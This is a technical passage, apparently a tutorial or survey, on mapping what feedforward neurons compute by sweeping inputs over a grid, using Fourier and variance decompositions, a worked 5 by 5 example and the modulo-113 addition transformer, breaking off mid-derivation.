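# Sweeping inputs across a grid to map what feedforward neurons compute

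## How an input sweep is made, read and fitted

In an input sweep, a researcher runs a neural network on every input in a chosen set and records how one part of the network responds to each. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its answers by examining the numbers inside it. The part under study is usually a neuron in a feedforward layer, or MLP. If the task takes two numbers, the neuron's responses can be plotted as a heatmap with one number along each axis. The heatmap often shows stripes or patches so regular that a short formula reproduces them. The formula is then a candidate description of what the neuron computes.

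Sweeping every possible input is practical only for tasks with few inputs. A network that adds two whole numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and the responses of 512 neurons to all of them take up about 26 megabytes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to run. Researchers therefore fix a template, such as a question about which month falls a given number of months after another, and sweep the values that fill its blanks. The results cover every prompt that fits the template but no others.

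### From tokens to a neuron

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The prompt for an addition task might consist of the tokens a, b and "=". An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

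Two kinds of layer add to it. Attention heads move information between positions: each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, mixes vectors from them in proportion, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feedforward layer then works on every position separately. Each of its neurons has a vector of input weights w and a bias, and from the stream x it computes

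pre-activation: z = w · x + bias

activation: n = ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

The neuron then adds n times a fixed output vector to the stream. At the last position, an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

Because z is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into one contribution per residual component. In a one-layer network at the "=" position, those components are the embedding of "=", its position vector and the output of each head. The first two are the same for every pair (a, b), so all variation across the sweep comes from the heads. Most large models also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so their split is exact only if the researcher holds the scale fixed.

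The attention determines where the two operands, a and b, first combine. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose heads give every token the constant weight ½. A neuron's pre-activation is then a function of a plus a function of b, so neither operand can change the other's effect until the ReLU. In an ordinary transformer, the attention weights depend on a and b and multiply what the heads carry, so the operands may already have combined before they reach the neuron.

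### The procedure

1. Choose the task, the range of each operand, and the position at which to record. For the prompt "a b =" that is the "=" sign, where the network gives its answer.
2. Run every pair. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that retraces the sweep of the 113 network, builds the full list of pairs, passes it through the network in one batch and keeps every internal value.
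3. Store the pre-activation and the activation as separate arrays. For the gated neurons of newer language models, whose output is a product, store both factors as well.
4. Reshape each neuron's list of P² values into a P by P grid and draw it.
5. Fit a formula, and count the free numbers in it.
6. Compute the variance explained: 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the grid's mean. Do this for every neuron, including the ugly ones.
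7. Run a replacement test.

The third step, recording pre-activations as well as activations, is the easiest to skip. Pre-activations are evidence about what a layer receives, while activations are evidence about what it computes from that input. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) relies on this distinction. It fits waves to pre-activations in GPT-J, a mid-sized language model, to separate the feedforward layers that take in the two operands from the later ones that take in their sum. A researcher who stores only activations can't tell from the grid alone whether a product of two waves came from attention or from ReLU.

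Practice varies a good deal on the sixth step. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots the pre-activation of one neuron, neuron 70, over all operand pairs beside a wave of frequency 11 that earlier theoretical work had predicted, and the two match almost perfectly. This is good evidence about that neuron, but a variance figure for every neuron would better support a claim about the layer. Variance figures also depend on the denominator. Balcells divides the energy at a neuron's best frequency by the energy in all the terms that use one frequency for both operands. This leaves out products of two different frequencies, so his fractions are somewhat higher than the share of the whole grid's variance.

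Yip and colleagues argue that describing a layer by evaluating it on every input amounts to a null interpretation, because it gives no understanding of how the layer works. The sweep covers every possible input, but its table of 12,769 values only restates what the neuron does. Fitting a formula with a handful of coefficients compresses the table into something a researcher can check, compare across neurons and reason from.

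A formula can explain most of a neuron's variance and still miss the part that later layers use. The replacement test checks for this. The researcher overwrites the neuron's activation with the formula's value on every input, runs the rest of the network, and compares accuracy and loss (the error measure that training minimises) with those of the original network. It helps to also run a baseline that replaces the activation with its average. If that doesn't hurt performance, the network did not need the neuron's variation for this task, and even a poor formula could pass the test.

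Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran such a test on most neurons of the 113 network, and the network lost no accuracy. Balcells ran a similar test and also saw no drop in performance. He cautiously concludes only that the test did not refute the hypothesis, as a drop would have.

Passing the replacement test is stronger evidence when the formula has few coefficients. A complete sweep leaves no unseen inputs on which to check a fit, so the protection against overfitting has to come from keeping the number of coefficients small. Nine coefficients cannot fit an arbitrary grid of 12,769 values, whereas a formula with 12,769 coefficients would fit perfectly and pass the replacement test without explaining anything.

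### Reading a grid

In each grid, a increases down the page and b increases to the right. A few patterns recur. The table's last column gives the share of the grid's variance explained by the additive part, which is the best approximation of the form f(a) + g(b).

| Pattern | Example | Reading | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes parallel to an axis | cos(2πa/P) | only one operand matters | 100% |
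| Repeating diagonal bands | cos(2π(a + b)/P) | the sum matters; with the opposite slope, the difference | 0% |
| Smooth diagonal ramp | a + b | the sum, on a linear scale | 100% |
| Half-plane with its edge on the diagonal | 1 if a > b, otherwise 0 | comparison | about 67% on a large grid |
| Patches or checkerboard | cos(2πa/P) · cos(2πb/P) | interaction | 0% |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse by eye because both have diagonal contours and both responses depend only on a + b. They differ in that a ramp involves no interaction between the inputs, while a wave is entirely interaction. The comparison row is also easy to misread, since an additive formula containing no comparison can explain two thirds of the variance of a perfect "greater than".

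Real grids mix these patterns. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) plots activations after ReLU over all 165 by 165 pairs of operands for a network trained on multiplication. The heatmaps show large blocks whose edges follow algebraic classes of the operands, with fine bands and checkerboards inside the blocks. The paper presents this as qualitative evidence against rote memorisation, which seems appropriate. A checkerboard shows that the neuron responds to the two operands jointly and periodically, but it does not determine the frequencies or a unique formula. Fast waves cannot be read by eye. At frequency 42 on a 113 by 113 grid, a full period spans fewer than three cells and the heatmap looks like woven cloth.

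### The two-dimensional Fourier transform

For such grids the standard tool is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. For an odd P,

f(a, b) = mean + sum over (k, l) of A(k, l) · cos(2π(ka + lb)/P + φ(k, l))

Here k and l are whole-number frequencies along the two axes, A is the height of each wave and φ is its shift. Since (k, l) and (−k, −l) describe the same wave, the sum includes only one of each such pair, which makes (P² − 1)/2 waves. Two numbers per wave plus the mean gives P² numbers, as many as the grid has cells, so the transform loses no information. It is useful only when most of the heights are close to zero, as they usually are for networks trained on modular addition.

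Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Local Interaction Basis* that the transform's waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the grid. Their variances therefore add up. A wave of height A contributes A²/2, and dividing this by the grid's total variance gives the wave's share without a regression.

The frequencies also sort the variance by kind. Waves with l = 0 depend on a alone and waves with k = 0 on b alone, and together they form the additive part. Every wave with both frequencies different from zero belongs to the interaction. Among these, k = l gives a function of the sum and k = −l a function of the difference. When a sum wave and a difference wave of the same frequency have equal heights, they merge into a product:

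½ · [cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)] = cos(x) · cos(y)

Bushnaq and colleagues switch to the product form whenever it gives the shorter description. The same grid can therefore have two correct labels that suggest different interpretations: "responds to the sum and to the difference" and "multiplies two waves".

Splitting a grid into an additive part and an interaction does not depend on waves. In each cell of any grid, the additive part is the row mean plus the column mean minus the grid mean, and the interaction is the remainder. Statisticians call this the analysis of variance. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) gives the general version, in which a function of many inputs splits into orthogonal effects whose variances sum to the total, so each effect's share of the variance can be read like the R² of a regression. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*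 (2024) gives the main limitation, which is that the inputs must be independent. A complete grid satisfies this because every a occurs with every b exactly once. A sweep over only the pairs with a > b does not, because larger values of a then come with larger values of b on average, so part of the variance could be credited to either operand.

Waves suit tasks in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do. A half-plane takes many frequencies to represent because its edge is sharp, so a threshold or a straight line is a better first guess for that shape.

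### A worked example on a 5 by 5 grid

Take a neuron whose pre-activation is

z(a, b) = cos(2πa/5) + cos(2πb/5)

for a and b from 0 to 4. The cosine takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Before ReLU the grid is a function of a plus a function of b, so the additive part explains 100% of its variance. Twelve of the 25 cells are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row mean |
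|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The grid mean is 0.42, and by symmetry the column means equal the row means. For the cell a = 0, b = 0, the additive part predicts 1.00 + 1.00 − 0.42 = 1.58, while the true value is 2.00. For a = 2, b = 2, it predicts −0.34, which no ReLU neuron can produce. The variance over the whole grid is 0.326. The additive part accounts for 0.258 of this, or 79%, and interaction accounts for the remaining 21%.

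The Fourier transform shows where the two shares sit. The wave in a alone has height 0.50 and explains 38.6% of the variance, and the wave in b alone explains the same. The sum wave cos(2π(a + b)/5) and the difference wave cos(2π(a − b)/5) each have height 0.26 and explain 10.3%. Everything else together comes to 2.3%. With the sum and difference waves merged into a product, the activation is close to

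0.42 + 0.50 · [cos(2πa/5) + cos(2πb/5)] + 0.52 · cos(2πa/5) · cos(2πb/5)

and this formula, with four coefficients, explains 97.7% of the variance. Balcells, whose course materials approximate ReLU in just this shape, admits that he did not fully follow the argument and took the product term on trust. On a grid this small anyone can compute it.

Yip and colleagues use an identity that explains where the product comes from: ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term is as additive as z and supplies nearly all of the 0.50 coefficient on the two single waves. All of the interaction comes from the |z|/2 term.

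The part of this neuron's response outside the 79% matters, because the network needs more than separate responses to each number to add modulo 5. If attention is constant and every neuron is purely additive, the logits are weighted sums of additive terms, so the score of answer c has the form F(a, c) + G(b, c). When the score of the right answer, c = a + b, is averaged over all pairs, every a meets every c exactly once, and so does every b. The same is true for the wrong answer c = a + b + 1, so the two averages are equal and the right answer cannot win on every pair.

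The interaction, by contrast, is enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a network of many neurons like this one, each with its own random shifts φ₁ and φ₂ inside the two cosines, and with an output weight for answer c that is a cosine shifted by φ₁ + φ₂. For an odd prime P, the paper proves that such a network gives (a + b) mod P with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. In the decomposition, each single-operand wave contains only one of the two shifts while the output weight contains both, so their product averages to zero over many neurons. The difference wave, which contains φ₁ − φ₂, averages out as well. Only the sum wave survives, so the network's answer comes entirely from roughly a tenth of each neuron's variance. The variance a component explains therefore doesn't show how useful it is, and measuring usefulness requires an intervention such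 as the replacement test.

### Three ways to vary the input

The sweeps described so far run over complete prompts. Researchers also vary one residual component while holding the others fixed, or skip the prompt and feed constructed vectors directly into the layer. These three methods can produce quite different grids or curves for the same neuron.

Complete prompts show what the neuron does while the network performs the task. The network reaches every state in the sweep during normal operation, so this is the safest basis for a claim about the task. But changing *a* changes everything downstream of it at once, including the attention weights, so we cannot tell from the grid which route the number took to the neuron.

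Varying one component isolates one route from the input to a neuron. Balcells multiplies the weight matrices along the path from a token through a single attention head to a neuron. The product gives that head's contribution to the neuron's pre-activation for each possible token, leaving out the attention weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, applies a related method to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. He combines the outputs of first-layer heads that spread their attention widely, and takes the normalising constants of their attention from one calibration text instead of recomputing them for each new text. Using only the weights and that text, he finds hundreds of context-sensitive neurons. The approximation depends on the constants staying stable across texts of a similar kind, which he argues they do.

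With ReLU, the result of a sweep can depend on the values of the inputs held fixed. In the 5 by 5 example, varying a with b fixed at 0 gives activations of 2.00, 1.31, 0.19, 0.19 and 1.31, a complete smooth wave. With b fixed at 2, the activations are 0.19, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who ran only the first sweep would report a neuron that follows a cosine, and one who ran only the second would report a detector for a = 0.

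Artificial vectors reveal the function that the layer computes over its whole input space, including the gaps between real inputs. A researcher can feed in a blend of two embeddings, or one embedding at twice its normal length, and see when the neuron switches on. These inputs are also the furthest from the network's actual work, because training did not directly shape the layer's behaviour at points that no prompt produces.

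Changing one component can also push a network's state outside its normal range, even when every value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Two natural states, (r, 0) and (0, r), lie on the circle's edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at distance 1.41r from the centre. They show that every shape except a box aligned with the axes has this problem. It therefore affects networks that store numbers as points on a circle. With five numbers, combining the cosine coordinate for 0 with the sine coordinate for 1 gives a point at radius 1.38 that represents no number.

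Whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the next computation. For a single neuron, that covers any change perpendicular to its input weights, since such a change leaves the pre-activation the same. They call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that stay inactive on natural inputs, because the network may then produce the expected answer by a mechanism it does not otherwise use.

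In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately built such cases by planting extra pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set the thresholds so high that the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions and tested which warning signs identified the ones that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Distance from the nearest natural state, the obvious candidate, did poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than those that succeeded without one.

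Their planted pathways show that the danger is possible, but are weaker evidence of how common it is. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of optimised search, barred from the directions that really carry the answer, relied on such neurons in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. Forcing later neurons back into the range they show on natural inputs, and seeing whether the answer survives, was a better check than distance. Small tasks suit this check because a complete sweep gives the exact range of every neuron. The check is weaker against pathways that keep each neuron within its range and make only the combination unnatural. Its score for those pathways fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

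## A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

The practice of sweeping a transformer's neurons over every possible input goes back to a small network that adds modulo 113. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first described the network in an online write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues turned the work into a paper the following year. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early on and much later, quite abruptly, starts to answer unseen ones correctly.

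### The network and its training

The network takes prompts of the form "a b =". It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and its residual stream holds 128 numbers at each position. The researchers left out LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step before each layer, so each pre-activation splits exactly into contributions from the residual components.

They trained the network for 40,000 steps, each using the same 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830. They also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep helping the network fit the training pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

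After training, the researchers ran the network on every pair of numbers and found periodic patterns almost everywhere. Head 0's attention from "=" to the first number, plotted over a and b, repeats with frequency 35, and neuron 0's activation repeats with frequency 42. In the embedding table, only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a substantial size: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 31 has no significant role after the embedding, and Nanda and Lieberum could not explain why the network keeps it. The other five are the network's key frequencies.

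### From angles to an answer

Nanda and colleagues propose an algorithm that treats addition as rotation. Each frequency k gives an angle w = 2πk/113. The embedding table has a separate entry for each input number a, so it can store any function of a, including cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place a on a circle at the angle wa. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at 113 because 113 steps of size w make a whole number of turns.

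Looking up the waves is easy for a network, but combining them requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The attention heads and the neurons have to supply these products. After that, the network needs a score for every candidate answer c, and the same kind of identity gives one:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

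For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, that happens only when c is the right answer.

Any single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which are one 113th of a turn away and score 0.998. For frequency 14, these are the answers that miss by 8. At frequency 35, the same answers score −0.990, so adding the two waves puts them far below the right answer. With all five key frequencies at equal height, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

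### The map from neurons to logits

To check the final step, the researchers multiplied the neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix. This gave a table of 113 rows and 512 columns containing each neuron's direct effect on each logit. Each column gives one neuron's effect as a function of c. Combinations of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, reproduce the table with an error less than 0.55% of the table's size, with both measured by the square root of the sum of squares.

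Each of the ten waves is paired with one weighted combination of the 512 neurons, and the researchers swept these combinations over all pairs too. The combination that multiplies cos(wc) at frequency 14 comes out as

44.6 · cos(wa) · cos(wb) − 43.6 · sin(wa) · sin(wb)

plus small terms. This is very nearly 44.1 · cos(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires. Across the ten combinations, a single wave in a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The logits themselves are a table of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers, about 1.44 million, and a formula with five coefficients, one for each cos(w(a + b − c)), explains 95% of their variance.

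*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher's reading notes on the paper, objects that this shows that a + b is present at the end, which the network's accuracy had already made clear, but not how the network computes it. The objection is fair, though accuracy alone would not have predicted ten waves at five frequencies. Seeing how the network forms the sum requires looking at single neurons and their inputs.

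### The formula for one neuron

The researchers fitted each neuron's activation with a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Degree 2 means that no term multiplies more than two waves together. The version in the 2022 write-up has nine terms and leaves out squares such as cos²(wa), which would bring in waves of twice the frequency. For neuron 0, with k = 42, the fit is:

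| Term | Coefficient | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.96 | neither operand |
| cos(wa) and cos(wb) | −0.49 each | one operand |
| sin(wa) and sin(wb) | −0.95 each | one operand |
| cos(wa) · cos(wb) | −0.18 | both |
| sin(wa) · sin(wb) | 0.67 | both |
| cos(wa) · sin(wb) and sin(wa) · cos(wb) | 0.64 each | both |

The write-up gives larger numbers than the table, from 10 to 109, which appear to be coefficients for waves scaled to unit length over the whole grid. The table converts them to ordinary wave heights. The formula explains more than 90% of the neuron's variance.

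The four single-operand terms supply 78% of the fitted variation and the products 22%, close to the split of 79% and 21% in the 5 by 5 example earlier. The products can also be regrouped with the angle-addition identities:

−0.42 · cos(w(a + b)) + 0.64 · sin(w(a + b)) + 0.25 · cos(w(a − b))

About a fifth of the fitted variation depends on the sum of the operands, which is the part the algorithm needs, and about 2% depends on their difference.

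For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a fit at one key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Together, those fits use 3,897 coefficients to approximate about 5.5 million activations. The neurons also affect the logits mainly through their own frequency. The 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14, for example, act almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency. Single-frequency neurons also appear outside transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks in which each hidden neuron becomes a wave of one frequency.

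Nanda and Lieberum also report a sixth group of neurons that belongs to no particular frequency. These neurons fire on every input, so ReLU never changes their values and they are effectively linear. The write-up leaves open how the network uses them.

### Replacing the neurons with their formulas

Nanda and colleagues then altered the network in several ways and measured its loss each time. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

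| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b, at the key frequencies, in each neuron | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten neuron combinations that the logits use | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |

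Replacing the 433 neurons did not reduce accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten combinations made the network worse than uniform guessing, so the network depends on the neurons' variation. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other single frequency did no harm.

In the third row, oddly, keeping only the waves in a + b lowers the loss by 77%, even though it removes most of what each neuron does, including all the single-operand terms.

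Part of the explanation is that the single-operand terms cancel when the output weights add up the neurons' outputs. Nanda and Lieberum find this cancellation here, and it also happens in the idealised network of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. If the terms don't quite cancel, the remainder adds noise to the logits, and deleting the terms removes that noise.

Memorisation probably left noise behind as well. The network spent its first 1,400 steps memorising the training pairs, built the wave mechanism alongside the memorised solution until about step 9,400, then removed most of the memorised solution over the next 4,600 steps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm until it is removed. The training record supports this, because when the researchers kept only the key frequencies in the logits of half-trained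 versions, performance on unseen pairs improved much earlier in training than the full network's did.

The 77% improvement is less dramatic than it sounds, because for a network this accurate, the loss on a pair depends exponentially on how far the right answer's logit leads the others. If all 112 wrong answers trailed equally, a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to a lead of 20.0 and a loss of 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ to a lead of 21.4. Noise can raise the loss by about that much without lowering the average lead. If it adds 2 to the lead on half the pairs and subtracts 2 on the other half, the loss grows by a factor of 7.4 where the lead shrinks and can fall at most to zero where the lead grows, so the average loss is 3.8 times as high.

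The formula that uses waves in a + b performs better than the network, so it copies the network slightly less accurately. The nine-term fits reproduce the network's loss to within 3%, which makes them better for predicting which pairs the network is least confident about. The waves in a + b explain more clearly how the network gets the answer right.

### Other seeds, moduli and training methods

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. Each learned to use three or four key frequencies, but the sets differed. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In all four networks, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing everything else improved it. Networks trained on this task therefore consistently use a few frequencies, but which ones they use depends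 on the starting weights.

The researchers also tried the moduli 53, 109 and 401, networks with two layers, and larger shares of training data. They conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the algorithm, but the cosine formula did not always fit closely. A network trained on 80% of the pairs solved the task with only two key frequencies, and the formula explained just 63.9% of the variance of its logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have sparse embeddings. At the lowest dropout rate, the formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance of their logits. All the moduli were prime, so the results don't cover cases where a frequency shares a factor with the modulus and several answers tie for the highest score.

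The networks never generalised when trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights instead of weight decay. The researchers suspect that such a penalty favours using few neurons, whereas the wave algorithm needs many. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani later applied the same type of penalty to the frequencies of the embedding and unembedding instead, and trained such models up to three times faster.

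### The path around the feedforward layer

The map from neurons to logits omits a second path, which carries the heads' outputs along the residual stream directly to the unembedding. Nanda and colleagues cut this path. Replacing its contents with their average raised the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, and replacing them with zero raised it to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change in either case.

The loss roughly tripled. The researchers acknowledge that this is a significant increase, but they ignore the path because the loss was so small to begin with. That seems reasonable, since by the same conversion as before, averaging the path away reduces the right answer's lead of 20 by about 1.1. This hardly matters for a claim about how the network chooses answers, though it would for a claim about its exact loss. Replacing the neurons, by comparison, changed the loss by only 3%.

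They also deleted the path around the attention heads, which carries the original contents of the "=" position to the neurons, and the loss jumped to 19.1. This path can't carry information about the operands, because the "=" position starts with the same vector in every prompt. Replacing that vector with its average would have changed nothing, but setting it to zero raised the loss because the vector adds a constant to each neuron's pre-activation and so determines where on the grid ReLU switches the neuron on.

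### How much of the multiplication happens in attention

All the grids in the study come from complete prompts, so changing the input *a* changed both the vector that the heads carry from the first position and the weight they give to it. The nine-term formula describes the whole route from prompt to neuron, and the multiplication in the formula could have happened anywhere along it.

The appendices to the 2023 paper allow a partial answer. The "=" position pays itself almost no attention, between 0.1% and 0.4% on average, so each head effectively divides its attention between a and b. It does so by comparing a score for a with a score for b. Since "=" is the same in every prompt, the score for a number depends on that number alone, and in each head the scores follow a wave of one frequency. The head's weight on a is then approximately

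½ + α · [cos(wa) − cos(wb)] + β · [sin(wa) − sin(wb)]

This formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in the four heads' weights. The frequencies are 35 for head 0, 42 for heads 1 and 3, and 52 for head 2. The weights vary widely, and in head 0 they cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

Call the part of the weight that varies D, so that the weight on a is ½ + D and the weight on b is ½ − D. If the head carries the vector V(a) from the first position and V(b) from the second, its output is

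½ · [V(a) + V(b)] + D · [V(a) − V(b)]

The first half is additive. The second half multiplies the waves in D by the waves in V, giving products such as cos(wa) · cos(wb) before any neuron is applied.

In heads 0 and 2, V consists almost entirely of the same frequency as the attention weights, so these heads already compute products at frequencies 35 and 52. Heads 1 and 3 both carry all five key frequencies, and their attention weights vary in almost exactly opposite ways, with α at 0.27 in one and −0.26 in the other. If they also carry the same vectors, their products cancel, leaving only V(a) + V(b). Nanda and colleagues conclude that this pair simply amplifies the embeddings, and speculate that the network needs amplifiers because weight decay keeps the embeddings small.

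On this reading, attention computes products at two of the five key frequencies. ReLU creates them at the other three (14, 41 and 42), which it can do from a purely additive input, as in the 5 by 5 example.

Neuron 0, however, does not quite fit this division of labour. It belongs to frequency 42, so its pre-activation should contain one wave in a, one wave in b and no products. Reflecting b about the peak of its wave would leave such a grid unchanged, and ReLU preserves this symmetry because it acts on each cell separately. The reflection also swaps the wave in a + b with the wave in a − b, so the two must have equal heights after ReLU. But in the fitted formula for neuron 0, the sum wave has height 0.77 and the difference wave has height 0.25.

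Most likely, some product terms at frequency 42 already reach the neuron from attention, which would mean that heads 1 and 3 do not cancel completely. The paper concludes that the two heads carry the same vectors by comparing the sizes of their frequency components, but vectors of equal size can point in different directions. One neuron's rounded coefficients are weak evidence against the published account. A direct test would be to measure neuron 0's pre-activations over the same 12,769 pairs, which would show any product terms present before ReLU. A second sweep with all attention weights fixed at ½ would show how many of those terms come from attention.

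## Rival formulas for the same modular-addition neurons

The nine-term polynomial is only one way to describe a modular-addition neuron. In the 5 by 5 example, a formula with four coefficients explained 97.7% of the grid, but the expression that generated the grid, ReLU of cos(2πa/5) + cos(2πb/5), is shorter and exact. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several descriptions of such neurons, with names that suggest different mechanisms. Some are the same function written in two ways, but others imply that the network does different things, and a sweep can settle those disagreements.

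### A network written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down the weights of a network that adds modulo p before training any. The network has one hidden layer and no attention, and it squares each pre-activation instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, and three phases α, β and γ, which shift its waves sideways:

pre-activation: z = cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β)

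activation: z²

output weight for answer c: cos(wc + γ)

With x = wa + α and y = wb + β, the square expands into

z² = 1 + ½ · cos(2x) + ½ · cos(2y) + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

Gromov draws α and β at random and sets γ = α + β, the same phase rule as in the idealised network of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. As in that network, all waves except the sum wave nearly cancel over many neurons. The sum wave contributes ½ · cos(w(a + b − c)) per neuron.

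The useful wave accounts for 40% of the neuron's variance under squaring and roughly a tenth under ReLU, so a squaring network has less unwanted variation to average away. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, rebuilt the network for p = 97 with 40 sets of random phases. With 128 neurons, accuracy was 99.97% under squaring but 75% under ReLU, which needed 512 neurons to reach 99.99%.

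Gromov also trained networks of this kind by gradient descent. Their weights became periodic, with α + β − γ clustered tightly around zero, and their phases cancelled the unwanted terms better than random phases did.

### The same formula in trained networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) call a neuron simple if its pre-activation is one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, both at the same frequency, and its output weights follow Gromov's phase rule. The definition leaves the ReLU unchanged, so a frequency, two phases and a scale are enough to describe a simple neuron.

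They tested this model on plain feedforward networks and on transformers with constant or learned attention, each with one to four layers. For each type, they trained ten networks at every combination of ten learning rates and more than a dozen strengths of weight decay. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy at a large share of the combinations. They also trained 500 one-layer networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. Narrow networks had small secondary frequencies in their pre-activations. These faded as the width grew, and the single-frequency fit improved.

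Sums of waves in a and waves in b were enough to describe pre-activations at every depth of plain feedforward networks, but only in the first layer of transformers. Later transformer layers also required a second-order term, a wave in a + b, whether attention was constant or learned. These layers take the outputs of earlier neurons as input, and those outputs already contain the a + b wave, so the later pre-activations need not be additive.

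Neuron 70 in *Assign and Add*, which closely matches Gromov's formula, belongs to a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. The transformer can take its operands from variables, as in "c = 1" followed by "c + 3". The vector entering its feedforward layer points in almost the same direction as the sum of two vectors, one computed from each operand. When the researchers fed that sum into the layer, bypassing the rest of the network, they got the right answer for 99.94% of operand pairs.

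This explains half of the match, because the wiring alone makes each pre-activation additive, as it does in a network with constant attention. Training only had to turn the two parts into cosines. The wiring also forces the two phases to be equal, although Gromov's formula lets them differ. The evidence comes from a single training run.

### One grid as a sum and as a product

A short identity connects the simple neuron to the formulas that look like multiplication. It is the earlier rule for merging a sum wave and a difference wave into a product, cos(u + v) + cos(u − v) = 2 · cos(u) · cos(v), with u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2:

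cos(x) + cos(y) = 2 · cos((x + y)/2) · cos((x − y)/2)

For a simple neuron whose phases are both φ, the pre-activation is therefore

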